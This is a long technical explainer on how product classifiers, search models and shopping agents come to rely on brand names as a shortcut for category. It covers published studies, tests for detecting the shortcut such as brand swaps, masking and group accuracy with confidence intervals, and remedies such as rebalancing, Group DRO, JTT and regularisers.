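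Current models can also reason at length before they answer, which might help them notice the word "refrigerator". In one task from *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), models predicted grades from data that included misleading features. Longer reasoning worsened the predictions of every Claude model tested, OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, but improved those of Qwen3-32B. A few worked examples in the prompt solved the problem for all the models. These models are now more than a year old, and a product title gives them far less to reason about than a table of data, so the result is mainly a reason not to assume that more reasoning removes a shortcut.

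### When "tf" meant Tom Ford

A large model can also fail by misidentifying the brand a shopper means. *K-CARE* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at JD.com that uses the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 to judge whether a product suits a search. For the search "tf perfume", the model accepted a perfume from Tiffany & Co. because it linked "tf" to Tiffany. The shopper wanted Tom Ford, so the model should have rejected the product.

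The researchers had already given the model a clue. Their system sends each query to JD.com's search engine and shows the model the top-ranked products, and here the top product was a Tom Ford perfume. The model saw this and still chose Tiffany. It rejected the Tiffany perfume only after extra training on how to use such clues. In that training, the model practised four tasks:

- explaining a query from its top-ranked products
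- predicting queries from a top-ranked product
- describing a product from the queries that led people to click on it
- predicting a product's properties from those queries alone

A stronger language model wrote the reasoning for these examples. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the relevance task itself.

Over the whole test of about 124,000 pairs, the effect was small. Ordinary fine-tuning gave a macro F1 of 80.97, and adding information from the top-ranked products raised it to 82.00. Adding information about the queries that lead to each product raised it to 82.16, and the extra training raised it to 82.39. The researchers then used the finished system to train a smaller model for the live site, where the share of searches with at least one bad match in the top ten fell from 12.10% to 11.39%. These gains cover every kind of error, so they don't show how often the system fixed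 a mistake about a brand.

The "tf" case is a single example, and both products were perfumes, so the model got the brand wrong but not the category. In an example closer to a brand shortcut, a shopper searched for Feitian Moutai, a Chinese liquor, and the candidate was from a different Moutai series. Chen and colleagues say the model tends to be too lenient when the brand matches but the exact product does not. They corrected this by showing the model a similar case with an explicit rule that the series has to match.

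Top-ranked products would be less useful clues when a brand releases its first product in a new category. If a shop's search engine returns only phones for "samsung", showing those results to a language model would reinforce the link between the brand and phones. Chen and colleagues argue that language models can tolerate some irrelevant results, but in this case nearly all the results would be phones.

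### Brand as a common cause in an agent's memory

An agent is a language model that carries out a task in steps, such as searching a shop, comparing items and buying one. Some agents store records of earlier tasks and look them up later. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) examines how these records can mislead an agent. In one of its examples, two other things are correlated because of the brand.

The misleading cue in that example is a customer rating above 4.3 stars. Reputable brands tend to get high ratings, and their products also tend to meet shoppers' common requirements. A high rating therefore correlates with a successful purchase even if it doesn't help cause one. The brand is a confounder, a common cause that makes two things look directly linked.

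Suppose brand X and brand Y each have 100 products. For X, 80% have high ratings and 80% meet the shopper's requirements. For Y, both figures are 20%. Within each brand, a product's rating is unrelated to whether it meets the requirements. Of the 100 products with high ratings, 80 are from X and 20 from Y, so 64 + 4 = 68 meet the requirements. Of the 100 with lower ratings, 16 + 16 = 32 do. The rating seems like a strong cue when the brands are combined, but it doesn't help predict which products of the same brand meet the requirements.

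The researchers looked for such patterns in WebShop, a simulated shop with 1.18 million products from Amazon and 12,087 written shopping instructions. They took 81 recorded shopping sessions and turned each instruction into conditions that a program can check. For example, "under $80" became a price below 80. They then built a causal graph of the sessions, using the order of events and statistical tests of which variables stay correlated when others are held fixed. They counted two variables as a spurious pair if they were correlated but no chain of causes led from one to the other. In the brand example, the correlation between rating and success fell from 0.51 to 0.09 when they held the brand fixed.

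This produced 10,545 pairs for WebShop. In 3,512 of them, the data include the common cause, as in the brand example. In 3,187, the common cause is missing from the data, as a seller's marketing budget might be. The other 3,846 arise from looking only at selected cases, such as products that reached the top three search results. Because all the pairs come from only 81 sessions, they must overlap heavily and are much less varied than 10,545 independent pairs would be.

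The test questions are worded to encourage the agent to use the misleading cue. In one, the agent is told that an item has 4.7 stars and asked whether to pick it over another. The right answer is yes only if the item also meets the shopper's requirements. With Qwen3.6-27B as the language model and no memory, the agent followed the misleading link in 14.3% of the shopping cases where the common cause was in the data. With four memory systems, the rate rose to between 51.4% and 63.8%. Memory also raised the agent's accuracy on ordinary shopping tasks, from 29.7% to between 44.3% and 83.5%. The researchers explain that a system good at finding relevant memories is also good at finding misleading ones.

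These figures cover all pairs of that type, and brand is the common cause in only some of them. Here the agent wrongly relies on the rating, and brand information would help correct that. Deleting brand names from the agent's memory would hide a common cause that it can currently check. In the Samsung case, by contrast, the model gives the brand itself too much weight.

### Preferring a brand and inferring a category

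Much recent work on brands and language models examines which brands the models recommend. In *Incumbent Advantage* (Chu and Hou, 2026), three commercial models each chose among ten skincare products, one from a real brand and nine from invented brands. When the products had the same price, rating and description, the models chose the real brand in all 670 trials.

The preference was easy to overcome. When the researchers compared one real and one invented brand, the invented brand needed an advantage of about 0.075 stars to win half the time. Across all conditions, price, ratings and reviews explained 82.4% of the variation in the models' rankings, and brand explained 1.2%. Chu and Hou describe brand as a tiebreaker that matters most when the model has little other information.

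This result is not evidence of the category shortcut. If every option is a moisturiser, a model's choice can't confuse product categories, however strongly it favours famous brands. A model could also rank Samsung above an unknown company and still classify both companies' refrigerators correctly. The result does raise the possibility that a clear product word would outweigh the brand in a title, but testing this would require varying the category.

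A second audit tests associations from category to brand. In *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*, Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, to recommend brands in five categories, such as cordless drills and hiking jackets. They listed the competing brands separately so they could see which ones the models left out. The models omitted many established brands, but could name some of them when the prompt included a distinctive detail about how the brand presents itself.

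A model may thus omit a brand that it has learned well. The probability that it names Samsung when asked for a refrigerator also differs from the probability that it predicts "refrigerator" from the word "Samsung". For a company that makes only refrigerators but has a tiny market share, the first probability should be low and the second high.

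## How can one tell whether a model is using the brand?

To check its own model, a shop can, in rough order of effort, compare accuracy across groups of products, leave some combinations of brand and category out of training, swap one brand name for another, or hide the brand. Each check needs test data chosen with brands in mind, because a random sample contains the same links between brand and category as the training data.

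### Why random test data give no warning

Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, trained classifiers on a widely used collection of real and fake news. All the real articles came from the news agency Reuters, so a model could score well by recognising the agency's style. DistilBERT reached an F1 of 0.9995 on validation articles that covered the same topics as the training data, but only 0.689 on other topics, even after Verma corrected for a change in the share of fake articles.

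A larger random sample would not have helped. Steinmann and colleagues distinguish correlations that exist in the world from those that arise from data collection. The link between a company and its main product is often of the first kind, so every fair sample will contain it.

Testing the model on another shop's catalogue may not reveal the problem either, because Samsung probably sells mostly phones there too. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) ranked models that answer questions by picking words out of a passage. They ranked them by how little they relied on known shortcuts, and again by their accuracy on various datasets. They then measured how well the rankings agreed, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Agreement was 0.70 for validation data from the training source. Among the outside datasets,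 it was 0.81 for TriviaQA, but 0.25 for SearchQA and 0.09 for NaturalQuestions. Several of these datasets contained the same shortcuts as the training data, so a model could do well on them by using a shortcut.

### Accuracy by group

The easiest test is to calculate accuracy for each combination of brand and correct category in the test listings, which requires no change to the model. A real shop has thousands of combinations, many with very few listings, so it may be more practical to pool them. Štefánik and colleagues split their test questions by whether a shortcut would give the right answer, then compared accuracy on the two parts. For brands, one part would contain listings in their brand's most common training category, and the other would contain the rest.

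Low accuracy on the exceptions can have other causes. Refrigerators may be hard to classify whoever makes them, so one should compare brand-A refrigerators with other brands' refrigerators. It also helps to look at the wrong answers. *UNMASK* includes a check that would work here, which is to compare how often the model predicts "phone" for brand-A products that are not phones and for other brands' products that are not phones. If the rates are 20% and 1%, the errors are associated with the brand, but another cue could still be responsible. For instance, a phone maker's refrigerators might have "smart" or "Wi-Fi" in their titles.

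The larger difficulty is the number of examples. The invented catalogue has 25 brand-A refrigerators among 1,000 listings, so a random fifth contains about five. Suppose the shop finds 25 new ones for testing and the model gets 20 right. The usual 95% confidence interval for a proportion p from n examples is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n),

which here gives 64% to 96%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that such intervals are too narrow for small tests. Even with 100 examples, they contained the true value only 92.5% of the time in simulations. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is

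(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

| Correct answers | Usual interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 45% to 115% | 38% to 96% |
| 20 of 25 | 64% to 96% | 61% to 91% |
| 25 of 25 | 100% to 100% | 87% to 100% |
| 200 of 250 | 75% to 85% | 75% to 84% |

If the model gets 20 of 25 brand-A refrigerators right, its true accuracy on them could plausibly be anywhere from just over 60% to about 90%, by Wilson's formula. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (2026) prefers the slightly more cautious Agresti–Coull formula but also considers Wilson's reasonable.

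All of these formulas assume that the listings are independent. If the 25 refrigerators are five models in five colours each, they provide much less information than 25 different products, and the true uncertainty is greater than the formulas give.

Another problem is that the worst of many groups can score low by chance. If a shop tests 200 groups of 25 listings each and the model's true accuracy is 90% in every group, there is still about an 85% chance that at least one group will score 72% or lower. A shop should therefore test its worst group again on new listings before concluding that the model has a problem with that brand.

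### Withholding combinations from training

A shop can simulate a product launch by removing one combination of brand and category from the training data, retraining the model, and testing it on that combination. Bansal and colleagues withheld whole categories in their Amazon experiment, so they could not distinguish the effect of an unfamiliar category from that of an unfamiliar pairing. If a shop withheld only Samsung refrigerators, the model could still learn from many other Samsung products and many refrigerators from other brands.

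One can compare a model trained without a brand's products in one category with a control model. Suppose a phone brand has 50 refrigerators in the catalogue, and an engineer sets aside 25 of them for testing. The first model trains without the other 25. The control trains on those 25 but not on 25 refrigerators from other brands, so both models train on the same number of refrigerators. If the control classifies 20 of the 25 test items correctly and the first model classifies 10 correctly, the missing combination of brand and category probably caused the difference. If most of the extra errors are refrigerators labelled "phone", a brand shortcut is the most likely explanation.

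This test shows what could happen when a brand enters a category, but it doesn't examine the model the shop uses now. Removing the exceptions makes the brand a perfect cue for phones, which may create a shortcut that the current model doesn't have. The test can also miss a problem if traces of the combination remain, such as a listing for a Samsung refrigerator's water filter, or if the base model learned before fine-tuning that Samsung makes refrigerators.

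The mix of categories in the test data can also distort the result. When Verma tested a simple word-based classifier on new topics, its F1 fell from 0.9905 to 0.8067. Restoring the original share of fake articles raised F1 to 0.9427, so most of the drop came from the changed mix and a poorly placed cut-off.

### Brand swaps

A brand swap isolates the name better than the other tests, because the rest of the title stays the same. The simplest result is the flip rate:

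flip rate = titles whose predicted category changes / titles tested.

In this invented example, an engineer takes 200 titles of brand-B refrigerators that the model classifies correctly and replaces the brand in three ways.

| Replacement for brand B | Changed predictions | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Brand A, which sells mostly phones | 30 | 15% |
| Brand C, which also sells refrigerators | 6 | 3% |
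| An invented name | 10 | 5% |

The swap to brand C shows how often the model changes its answer when the new name has no link to phones. About 12 of the 15 percentage points are therefore specific to brand A. The random logos in the CLIP experiments served the same purpose.

Some of the 30 flips may be correct, or at least reasonable. Suppose 20 of the titles never name the product, as in "Brand-B FrostLine 300", and 14 of the flips occur in these. After the swap, the title reads "Brand-A FrostLine 300", and someone who had never heard of FrostLine might also guess that it is a phone. The other 16 flips occur in the 180 titles that contain the word "refrigerator", so they are errors, and the error rate for these titles is 8.9%.

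Whether the output should change also depends on the model's task. If "case for Samsung phone" becomes "case for LG phone", the predicted category should stay the same, but the search results should change.

A flip rate can also miss a shortcut. If a swap lowers the probability of "refrigerator" from 99% to 55%, the prediction doesn't flip, but the model has used the name. Recording the change in probability as well would reveal this.

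Swapping only the brand can produce a title that makes no sense, such as "LG Galaxy S24", since Galaxy is a Samsung product line. *The Popular Get More Popular* dealt with this by replacing every name on a product page, including technologies, codes and the web address. Four models then ranked the page in a group of five. Its average position was 3.21 with real names and 3.65 with invented ones. Inventing only the product name accounted for 0.14 of the 0.44 positions lost, and inventing the brand accounted for the other 0.30.

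The same experiment shows why it is not enough to replace the brand with an invented one. With the same invented product name, the page ranked 0.19 positions higher with a less popular real brand than with an invented brand. Part of the effect of an invented brand name may therefore come from its unfamiliarity.

*Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026) has the same ambiguity. In its simulated shop, changing "Neutrogena" to the invented "Neutrovia" cut an item's likes from 468 to 332. The simulated shoppers may have been drawn to Neutrogena or put off by an unknown name. Chu and Hou considered whether the models in their own experiments penalised invented names, and argued against this explanation because the models readily switched from the real brand once a sign of quality favoured another. For category tests, it is safest to use several real brands and include an invented one only as an extra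 comparison.

### Masking the brand

Masking replaces the brand with a neutral placeholder, or covers the logo in a picture. Bansal and colleagues' token-importance score is one version of this. Checking whether masking improves the model's answers is more useful. If a brand shortcut causes the errors, masking should raise accuracy on brand-A refrigerators and perhaps lower it on brand-A phones, where the brand was helping.

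Masking a brand name doesn't necessarily hide the brand. "Galaxy" still identifies Samsung, and companies often use their own patterns of letters and digits in model numbers, as in the JD.com query "Black 16pro".

To test how much such clues reveal, *The Popular Get More Popular* removed all the names from 24 product pages and asked four language models to guess the brand. They were right 38% of the time. They identified Trek from an electric bicycle page in 92% of attempts and The Ordinary from two skincare pages in every attempt, but never identified the brand for some of the insurance pages. Product titles contain far less text, so they may reveal less about the brand once the model number is removed. A shop could check this by training a separate classifier to predict the brand from masked titles.

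Automatic masking can also miss names. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) used software to find and replace names in a large collection of text, and the software missed 10% to 13% of the mentions. It was more likely to miss rare names, so a shop that relied on similar software might leave many of its smallest brands visible.

A small change in a model's score after masking a source's name doesn't prove that the model ignores the source. The name "Reuters" appeared in 99.2% of the real articles in Verma's collection and in almost none of the fake ones. Removing it, along with topic labels and duplicate articles, only lowered the word-based classifier's F1 from 0.9935 to 0.9814. Deleting the 1,000 most heavily weighted words still left an F1 of 0.926, because Reuters' style ran through the whole text.

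A large drop doesn't prove a shortcut either. In *Anonymization and Information Loss*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to predict from companies' conference calls whether their credit ratings would be downgraded. Masking names and numbers made the predictions worse, even for calls held after the model's training ended, when it could not have memorized the outcome.

In an example from Wu and colleagues, laying off 10,000 people could be a bad sign at a struggling retailer and a good one at a profitable technology company, but the sentence is the same for both once the company's name is masked. They attributed about 41% of the loss to missing or different evidence and 59% to the model interpreting the same passages differently. The brand in a product title may likewise help a model interpret an ambiguous word or a model number.

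### Searching for unknown shortcuts

These four tests require someone to suspect the brand first. *UNMASK*, from August 2026, searches for cues in text without a list of suspects. It works in five steps:

1. GPT-4o reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes patterns. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false, such as a check for "no", "not" or "never" in the second of two sentences.
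2. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the code matches its description. GPT-4o corrects faulty code, and the program merges near-duplicates.
3. A statistical filter keeps patterns that are correlated with a label, provided that the correlation also appears in examples set aside for the purpose.
4. The program checks whether the classifier predicts that label too often when the pattern is present but the label is wrong.
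5. GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct answer. The code confirms the removal, Qwen3-32B checks the answer, and the program measures the effect on the classifier.

The last step calculates

change = P(label, given the edited text) − P(label, given the original text).

A pattern counts as a shortcut if removing it lowers the probability of the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average and the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. In the sentence-pair task, GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns from 5,000 examples. After checking and merging, 172 remained, and the program tested the ten best. Removing overlapping words lowered the probability by 11 to 15 points, and removing negation lowered it by about 8.

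It confirmed nine in ten patterns for BERT and six in ten for RoBERTa, but these figures don't measure what share of the models' shortcuts the patterns cover, because nobody has a complete list of those shortcuts. Better evidence is that the ten patterns included the task's three best-known shortcuts: word overlap, negation and sentence length. In a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not, the patterns covered six of the eight groups of people that human annotators had marked, missing only men and women. A simpler method, which listed the words most closely tied to the labels, found none of the eight because its top ten words were all insults.

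The one pattern that failed the test for both models had the strongest correlation of the ten. It consisted of words like "always" in one sentence and "never" in the other. Removing it lowered the probability by 7.4 points, about as much as for some confirmed patterns, but there were only 27 usable examples. The pattern could be a real shortcut that the test was too small to confirm. Rare brands would cause the same difficulty, since a brand with 0.1% of a shop's listings would appear about five times in a sample of 5,000.

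*UNMASK* checked for false alarms on film reviews, where the filter found words such as "terrible" and "excellent", which are legitimate evidence of a reviewer's opinion. It confirmed none of the five patterns it could test in one dataset and none of the eight in another. With zero out of 13, however, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 23% by the Wilson formula. The check also used only one model and one training run, and didn't include an irrelevant cue that the model was known to ignore.

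A human reviewer judged that 94 of 100 edits had kept the correct answer. But an edit can change other things in a sentence, and *UNMASK* often removes several patterns at once, so the measured effect may be larger than that of any one cue. *UNMASK* also can't find a shortcut that is hard to write as a simple rule, such as a company's writing style, though a brand name is easy to write as one.

### Checking such methods against known shortcuts

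A stricter check starts with models whose shortcuts are already known. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) did this with sound recordings in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers*. They trained networks to recognise five kinds of sound. In one version of the training data, every clip of the target sound also contained a particular companion sound, such as laughter with applause. In the other, the companion sound never appeared.

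They then took the networks trained with the companion and tested them on clips with and without it. The scores average how often a network recognised the target and how often it rejected other sounds.

| Target and companion | Score with companion | Score without | What the method reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause and laughter | 0.94 | 0.87 | "laughter" |
| Car and male speech | 0.90 | 0.77 | "male speech" |
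| Liquid and female speech | 0.85 | 0.58 | "speaking" |
| Bird and wind | 0.89 | 0.71 | "continuous sound" |
| Dog and clock | 0.79 | 0.80 | nothing about clocks |

Four networks did significantly worse without the companion, so Bolaños and colleagues concluded that those networks had learned the shortcut. The evidence is weaker for birds, because the network trained without wind also scored higher on the windy clips (0.85 against 0.76), which may have been easier.

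The method finds shortcuts by blanking out short stretches of a recording and measuring how the prediction changes. It keeps the tenth of each recording that affects the prediction most and has six audio-language models describe it. A language model then summarises the descriptions of 30 clips, keeping only ideas that came from at least three of the six models. The method clearly named three of the four shortcuts. For the fourth, one model identified wind, but the method discarded that answer because fewer than three models gave it.

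Bolaños and colleagues report no false alarms, but their scoring checked only whether the expected sound was on the list. For the applause network trained without laughter, the list also included "explosion" and "beep". The researchers suspect that the "explosion" was a misidentified burst of applause and that the "beep" was music cut short. Someone who did not know what the network had learned would have to investigate both.

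A shop could check any method it plans to use in the same way. It could remove every exception for one brand from a copy of its catalogue, train a model on that copy, and confirm with brand swaps that the model has learned the shortcut. It could then see whether the method finds that brand.

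## What reduces reliance on the brand, and what does it cost?

The simplest remedy is to delete brand names from the data, but searches for a brand or its accessories depend on them. Searches at IKEA depend on series names in a similar way. Agapaki and Gill (2026), in *Negative Data Mining for Contrastive Learning in Dense Retrieval at IKEA.com*, report that 18.2% of the distinct queries in 28 days of Canadian search logs contained a series name, such as "billy bookcase" or just "kallax". Without the names, the first query would become a search for any bookcase and the second would be empty.

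Deletion would also leave other clues to the brand, such as model numbers. A shop could limit the damage by deleting brand names only from the classifier's input and keeping them for search. Even so, in the invented catalogue, the classifier's accuracy would fall from 95% to 90%, and it would have no clue to the category of a title like "Brand-B FrostLine 300". Most other remedies therefore try to weaken the brand's influence without removing the name.

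### Rebalancing and brand swaps

The invented catalogue has 475 listings in each of the two usual groups and 25 in each of the two unusual ones. An engineer could balance it by keeping 25 listings from every group, but this would discard 900 of the 1,000 listings. Including each unusual listing 19 times would keep all the data and bring every group to 475, but the model might memorise the 50 repeated titles.

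Brand swaps can supply more varied titles. The engineer copies 450 of brand B's refrigerator titles, changes the brand to A, and keeps the label "refrigerator". The engineer then copies 450 of brand A's phone titles and changes the brand to B, which gives a catalogue of 1,900 listings in which the brand no longer predicts the category. This works even if brand A has never sold a refrigerator. However, some copies will be misleading, since "Brand-A FrostLine 300" contains no evidence that the item is a refrigerator. In data for a search engine, the engineer would also have to change which listings match which searches, because an item with the new brand no longer suits a search for the old one.

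Bansal and colleagues tried a cruder method, which they call MaskReg, in their Amazon experiment. It hides random words in a title and trains the model to give the shortened title the same embedding as the full one. MaskReg raised precision from 28.31 to 29.09 in the categories withheld from training, but lowered it from 38.74 to 37.92 in the others. Because it picks words at random, it is as likely to hide "refrigerator" as "Samsung". A brand swap might do better because it leaves the product word in place.

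### Choosing which examples to keep

Engineers often train on part of their data to save computing time, and the choice of examples can strengthen or weaken a shortcut. Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues tested this on ten datasets with known spurious correlations in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (2025). In one comparison, they kept 40% of each dataset, choosing examples at random, to balance the groups as far as possible, or by difficulty. An example counted as difficult if a preliminary model's predicted probabilities were far from the correct label. The table shows worst-group accuracy for four of the datasets.

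| Dataset | Random | Balanced | Hardest | Easiest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 58.2% | 83.3% | 74.6% | 30.2% |
| Celebrities' hair colour | 58.9% | 71.1% | 38.3% | 79.0% |
| Online comments (text) | 77.4% | 72.0% | 63.0% | 43.2% |
| Sentence pairs (text) | 60.5% | 57.6% | 46.0% | 46.0% |

The Waterbirds results fit the usual account. The easiest pictures mostly fit the shortcut, so keeping only those removes the exceptions the model needs. But the hair-colour results contradict that account. Balancing beat random selection in seven of the ten datasets, but both balancing and keeping the hardest examples did worse than random selection in the two text datasets. Two datasets are not much evidence, but they are closer to product titles than bird photographs are, so a shop shouldn't assume that balancing will help.

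Very small subsets of hard examples gave especially poor results. The hardest examples can include mislabelled ones, such as a phone filed under refrigerators. When Dharmasiri and colleagues left out the hardest 3%, worst-group accuracy improved in several of the cases where it had collapsed.

North Carolina State University's *New Technique Overcomes Spurious Correlations Problem in AI* (2025) describes a method that reduces reliance on shortcuts by removing a small part of the training data, consisting of hard examples. The method does not require anyone to identify the shortcut first. The researchers reason that a noisy or ambiguous example forces a model to use whatever irrelevant cue is available. If a photograph shows a dog's collar clearly but the dog itself unclearly, the model can learn to look for collars.

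This seems to contradict the results for Waterbirds, but "hard" may cover two kinds of listing. A phone titled only "Brand-A X200" is hard because the title lacks a product word, and learning from it strengthens the link between brand and category. A brand-A refrigerator is hard because it breaks that link. A shop would want to remove the phone from its training data and keep the refrigerator. A difficulty score alone might not distinguish them, but the brand and category fields in the shop's catalogue could.

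### Hard negatives from the same brand

The choice of non-matching products used to train a search model affects how much it relies on the brand. For the query "Samsung refrigerator", a Samsung phone is a useful hard negative because it reduces this reliance, as the calculation with the contrastive loss showed. But if the engineer labels an LG refrigerator a non-match, the model can reject it only by using the brand, so training increases the brand's weight.

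Agapaki and Gill used both types of negative example at IKEA, with attributes such as colour in place of brands. For "white sofa", one negative was a white table and another was a black sofa. A language model scored how well products matched each query, and pairs with low scores became negatives. The researchers added about 448,000 of these examples to 7.2 million with random negatives, and trained each version of the model five times.

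On 100 real queries, the share of the top ten results in a correct category rose from 73.4% to 76.0%, but recall, the share of relevant products that appeared in the top ten, stayed at 41.2%. On queries written by a language model, both measures rose by more than four percentage points. Those queries were much narrower, matching an average of 1.7 categories compared with 12.5 for the real ones.

More artificial data did not help. One version added about 450,000 examples, including some that contrasted product series, such as one that marked a Billy bookcase as a non-match for the query "KALLAX". Category accuracy stayed at 76.0% and recall fell to 38.3%. The added examples covered other kinds of query too, so the ones with series names may not have caused the drop in recall.

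IKEA then tested the model with the first set of hard negatives on its live site for two weeks, using queries of at least three words. Half the traffic went to the new model, and there was no significant difference in clicks, additions to the basket or other engagement. The test may have missed a small benefit to shoppers, because many searches end without a click whatever the results, and restricting it to longer queries left less data.

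Hard negatives can also introduce errors, as *Mine and Refine* (Xi, Saboo and colleagues, 2026) describes at the delivery company DoorDash. The usual way to find hard negatives is to run the current model and take highly ranked products not labelled as matches. Many of these are acceptable substitutes, such as the same product from another brand. Labelling them as non-matches adds noise to the data. It would also teach the model to require the brand even when the shopper doesn't.

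DoorDash's solution was to check the labels with a small language model, fine-tuned on human judgements to sort query-product pairs into relevant, partly relevant (a substitute or an accompanying product) and irrelevant. The model agreed with people on 87.6% of 105,000 pairs. DoorDash then paired each query with its 100 to 200 top-ranked products and had this model label the new pairs. Irrelevant products in the top half became hard negatives, and relevant or partly relevant products in the bottom half became hard positives, which are matches the search model had ranked too low.

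The second round of training used a loss with a separate similarity target for each label. It pushed relevant products above 0.75 and irrelevant ones below 0.25, with substitutes in between. An LG refrigerator could therefore score lower than a Samsung one without scoring as low as an irrelevant product, such as a shoe. The original examples stayed in the training data because leaving out the original negatives made the model forget much of what it had learned.

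In a month-long live test, the new search model raised the add-to-basket rate by 2.5%, the purchase rate by 1.1% and the value of orders by 0.9%. All three gains were statistically significant. They reflect the whole method, including better handling of misspellings, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of hard negatives. Neither company reported how often its model confused products of the same brand.

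### Giving exceptions more weight

An engineer can also leave the data unchanged and alter how much each example counts. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, tries to minimise the loss on the group where the model does worst instead of the average loss. The version that Sagawa and colleagues tested on Waterbirds repeats these steps:

1. Calculate the average loss in each group.
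2. Multiply each group's weight by e^(step size × loss), then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. Adjust the model to reduce the weighted total of the losses.

Take the classifier from earlier that has fitted the brand and not yet the product word. It gives the correct label a probability of 95% in the usual groups and 5% in the unusual ones. The losses are −ln 0.95 = 0.05 and −ln 0.05 = 3.00. Suppose all four groups start with equal weight and the step size is 1:

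| Group | Loss | Starting weight | Multiplied by | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brand-A phones | 0.05 | 25% | 1.05 | 2.5% |
| Brand-A refrigerators | 3.00 | 25% | 20 | 47.5% |
| Brand-B refrigerators | 0.05 | 25% | 1.05 | 2.5% |
| Brand-B phones | 3.00 | 25% | 20 | 47.5% |

This exactly reverses the groups' shares of the catalogue. In ordinary training, the gradient had fallen to 0.076 for the product word and was zero for the brand. After reweighting, the gradients are 0.72 for the word and −0.90 for the brand, so the next step raises the word's weight and lowers the brand's. In practice the step size is closer to 0.01, so these weights shift gradually over many steps.

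As the model improves on the exceptions, their loss falls and the group weights even out. In this catalogue, the final classifier ignores the brand and gets 90% right in every group. This raises worst-group accuracy from 0% to 90%, but lowers overall accuracy from 95% to 90% if the brands keep selling the same mix of products.

A large network can avoid this outcome by memorising the 25 brand-A refrigerators. Their loss then drops to zero and the reweighting has no further effect, but the network would still misclassify the next brand-A refrigerator. Sagawa and colleagues therefore used strong penalties on large weights or stopped training early. They also tried adding C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a number the engineer chooses. With C = 1, a group of 25 gets an extra 0.20 and a group of 475 gets 0.05, so training emphasises small groups more even after the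 model has fitted them.

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example and for the validation examples that engineers use to choose settings. This is a serious obstacle with photographs, where someone would have to label every background. A shop can usually form groups from the brand and category fields in its catalogue, but many of these groups contain only one or two listings. It could instead use two groups per category, one for listings in their brand's usual category and one for the rest.

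Just Train Twice, or JTT, does not need group labels for the training data:

1. Train a first model briefly.
2. Collect the training examples it gets wrong.
3. Train a second model with those examples repeated many times.

If the first model classifies by brand, its errors in the invented catalogue are exactly the 50 exceptions. Counting each of them 19 times gives them the same total weight as the other 950 listings, so the brand no longer predicts the category. Engineers still need some validation examples with group labels to choose how long to train the first model and how many times to repeat its errors. If they train it for too long, it may memorise the exceptions and leave no errors to repeat. JTT also repeats mislabelled listings, because a correct prediction counts as an error when the label is wrong.

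Group DRO and JTT are easiest to apply to classifiers, which have a fixed list of categories. For a bi-encoder, an engineer would have to define groups of pairs, such as queries paired with non-matching products of the same brand. The evidence for these methods comes mostly from classifiers, so their effect on product search is uncertain.

### Staying close to the base model

Bansal and colleagues designed two remedies for bi-encoders, neither of which requires group labels or a list of brands. Both are regularisers, extra terms in the loss that discourage certain solutions. They rely on the base model, which was trained on broader data and so is less likely to have the shop's shortcuts.

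The simpler one, OutReg, penalises any change in a title's embedding:

penalty = (new embedding − base embedding)²,

where squaring means adding up the squared differences between the two lists of numbers. This restrains the brand's influence, but it also restrains everything useful that the model could learn from the shop's data.

The other, ITVReg, leaves the embedding free to change and restrains only the importance of words. It hides a random selection of words in a title X to make a shorter title X′, then compares how much this matters to each model:

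penalty = (s(X, X′) in the new model − s(X, X′) in the base model)²,

where s is the cosine similarity. Suppose hiding "rowe" in the title of the Rowenta cleaning kit leaves a similarity of 0.95 in the base model but 0.60 in the fine-tuned one. The penalty is 0.35² = 0.1225. If training brings the second similarity up to 0.90, the penalty falls to 0.0025. The brand can still matter, but not much more than it did in the base model. An engineer multiplies the penalty by a chosen number and adds it to the contrastive loss.

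The table gives precision at rank 1 in the Amazon experiment.

| | Categories in the training queries | Withheld categories |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20.01 | 30.61 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 38.74 | 28.31 |
| ITVReg | 38.77 | 29.53 |
| OutReg | 37.66 | 31.21 |

ITVReg recovered about half of what fine-tuning had lost in the withheld categories, with no measurable loss in the familiar ones. OutReg was the only method to beat the base model in the withheld categories, but it lost about one point in the familiar ones. Its losses were concentrated on popular products, which a shop may care about most.

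The better choice depends on how many searches involve new categories. By these figures, OutReg beats plain fine-tuning on average once new categories make up more than 27% of queries, and it beats ITVReg above 40%. Few shops change that quickly, so ITVReg seems the better default. A test on a later year's catalogue gave a similar ordering, with OutReg scoring 27.60, ITVReg 27.08 and plain fine-tuning 26.02.

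Both methods depend on the quality of the base model. When Bansal and colleagues fine-tuned a weaker base model on AskUbuntu questions and tested it on other AskUbuntu questions, OutReg scored 56.9, plain fine-tuning 65.7 and ITVReg 71.2. With a stronger base model, OutReg also beat plain fine-tuning, by 73.0 to 68.1. If the base model already links Samsung too closely to phones, both penalties will tend to preserve that link.

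These averages also don't show that either method fixes brand errors, and OutReg did not fix the Rowe wrench error. ITVReg brought the importance of "rowe" back near its level in the base model. This is more direct evidence than the averages, but it covers only one title.

### Correcting a trained model

If a model has learned the product cue but gives it too little weight, an engineer may only need to retrain the last layer. This method, called last-layer retraining or deep feature reweighting, keeps the other layers fixed and trains the last one on a small balanced dataset. Tsoy and Konstantinov found that the last block of an image network caused most of the forgetting, which suggests why this could work.

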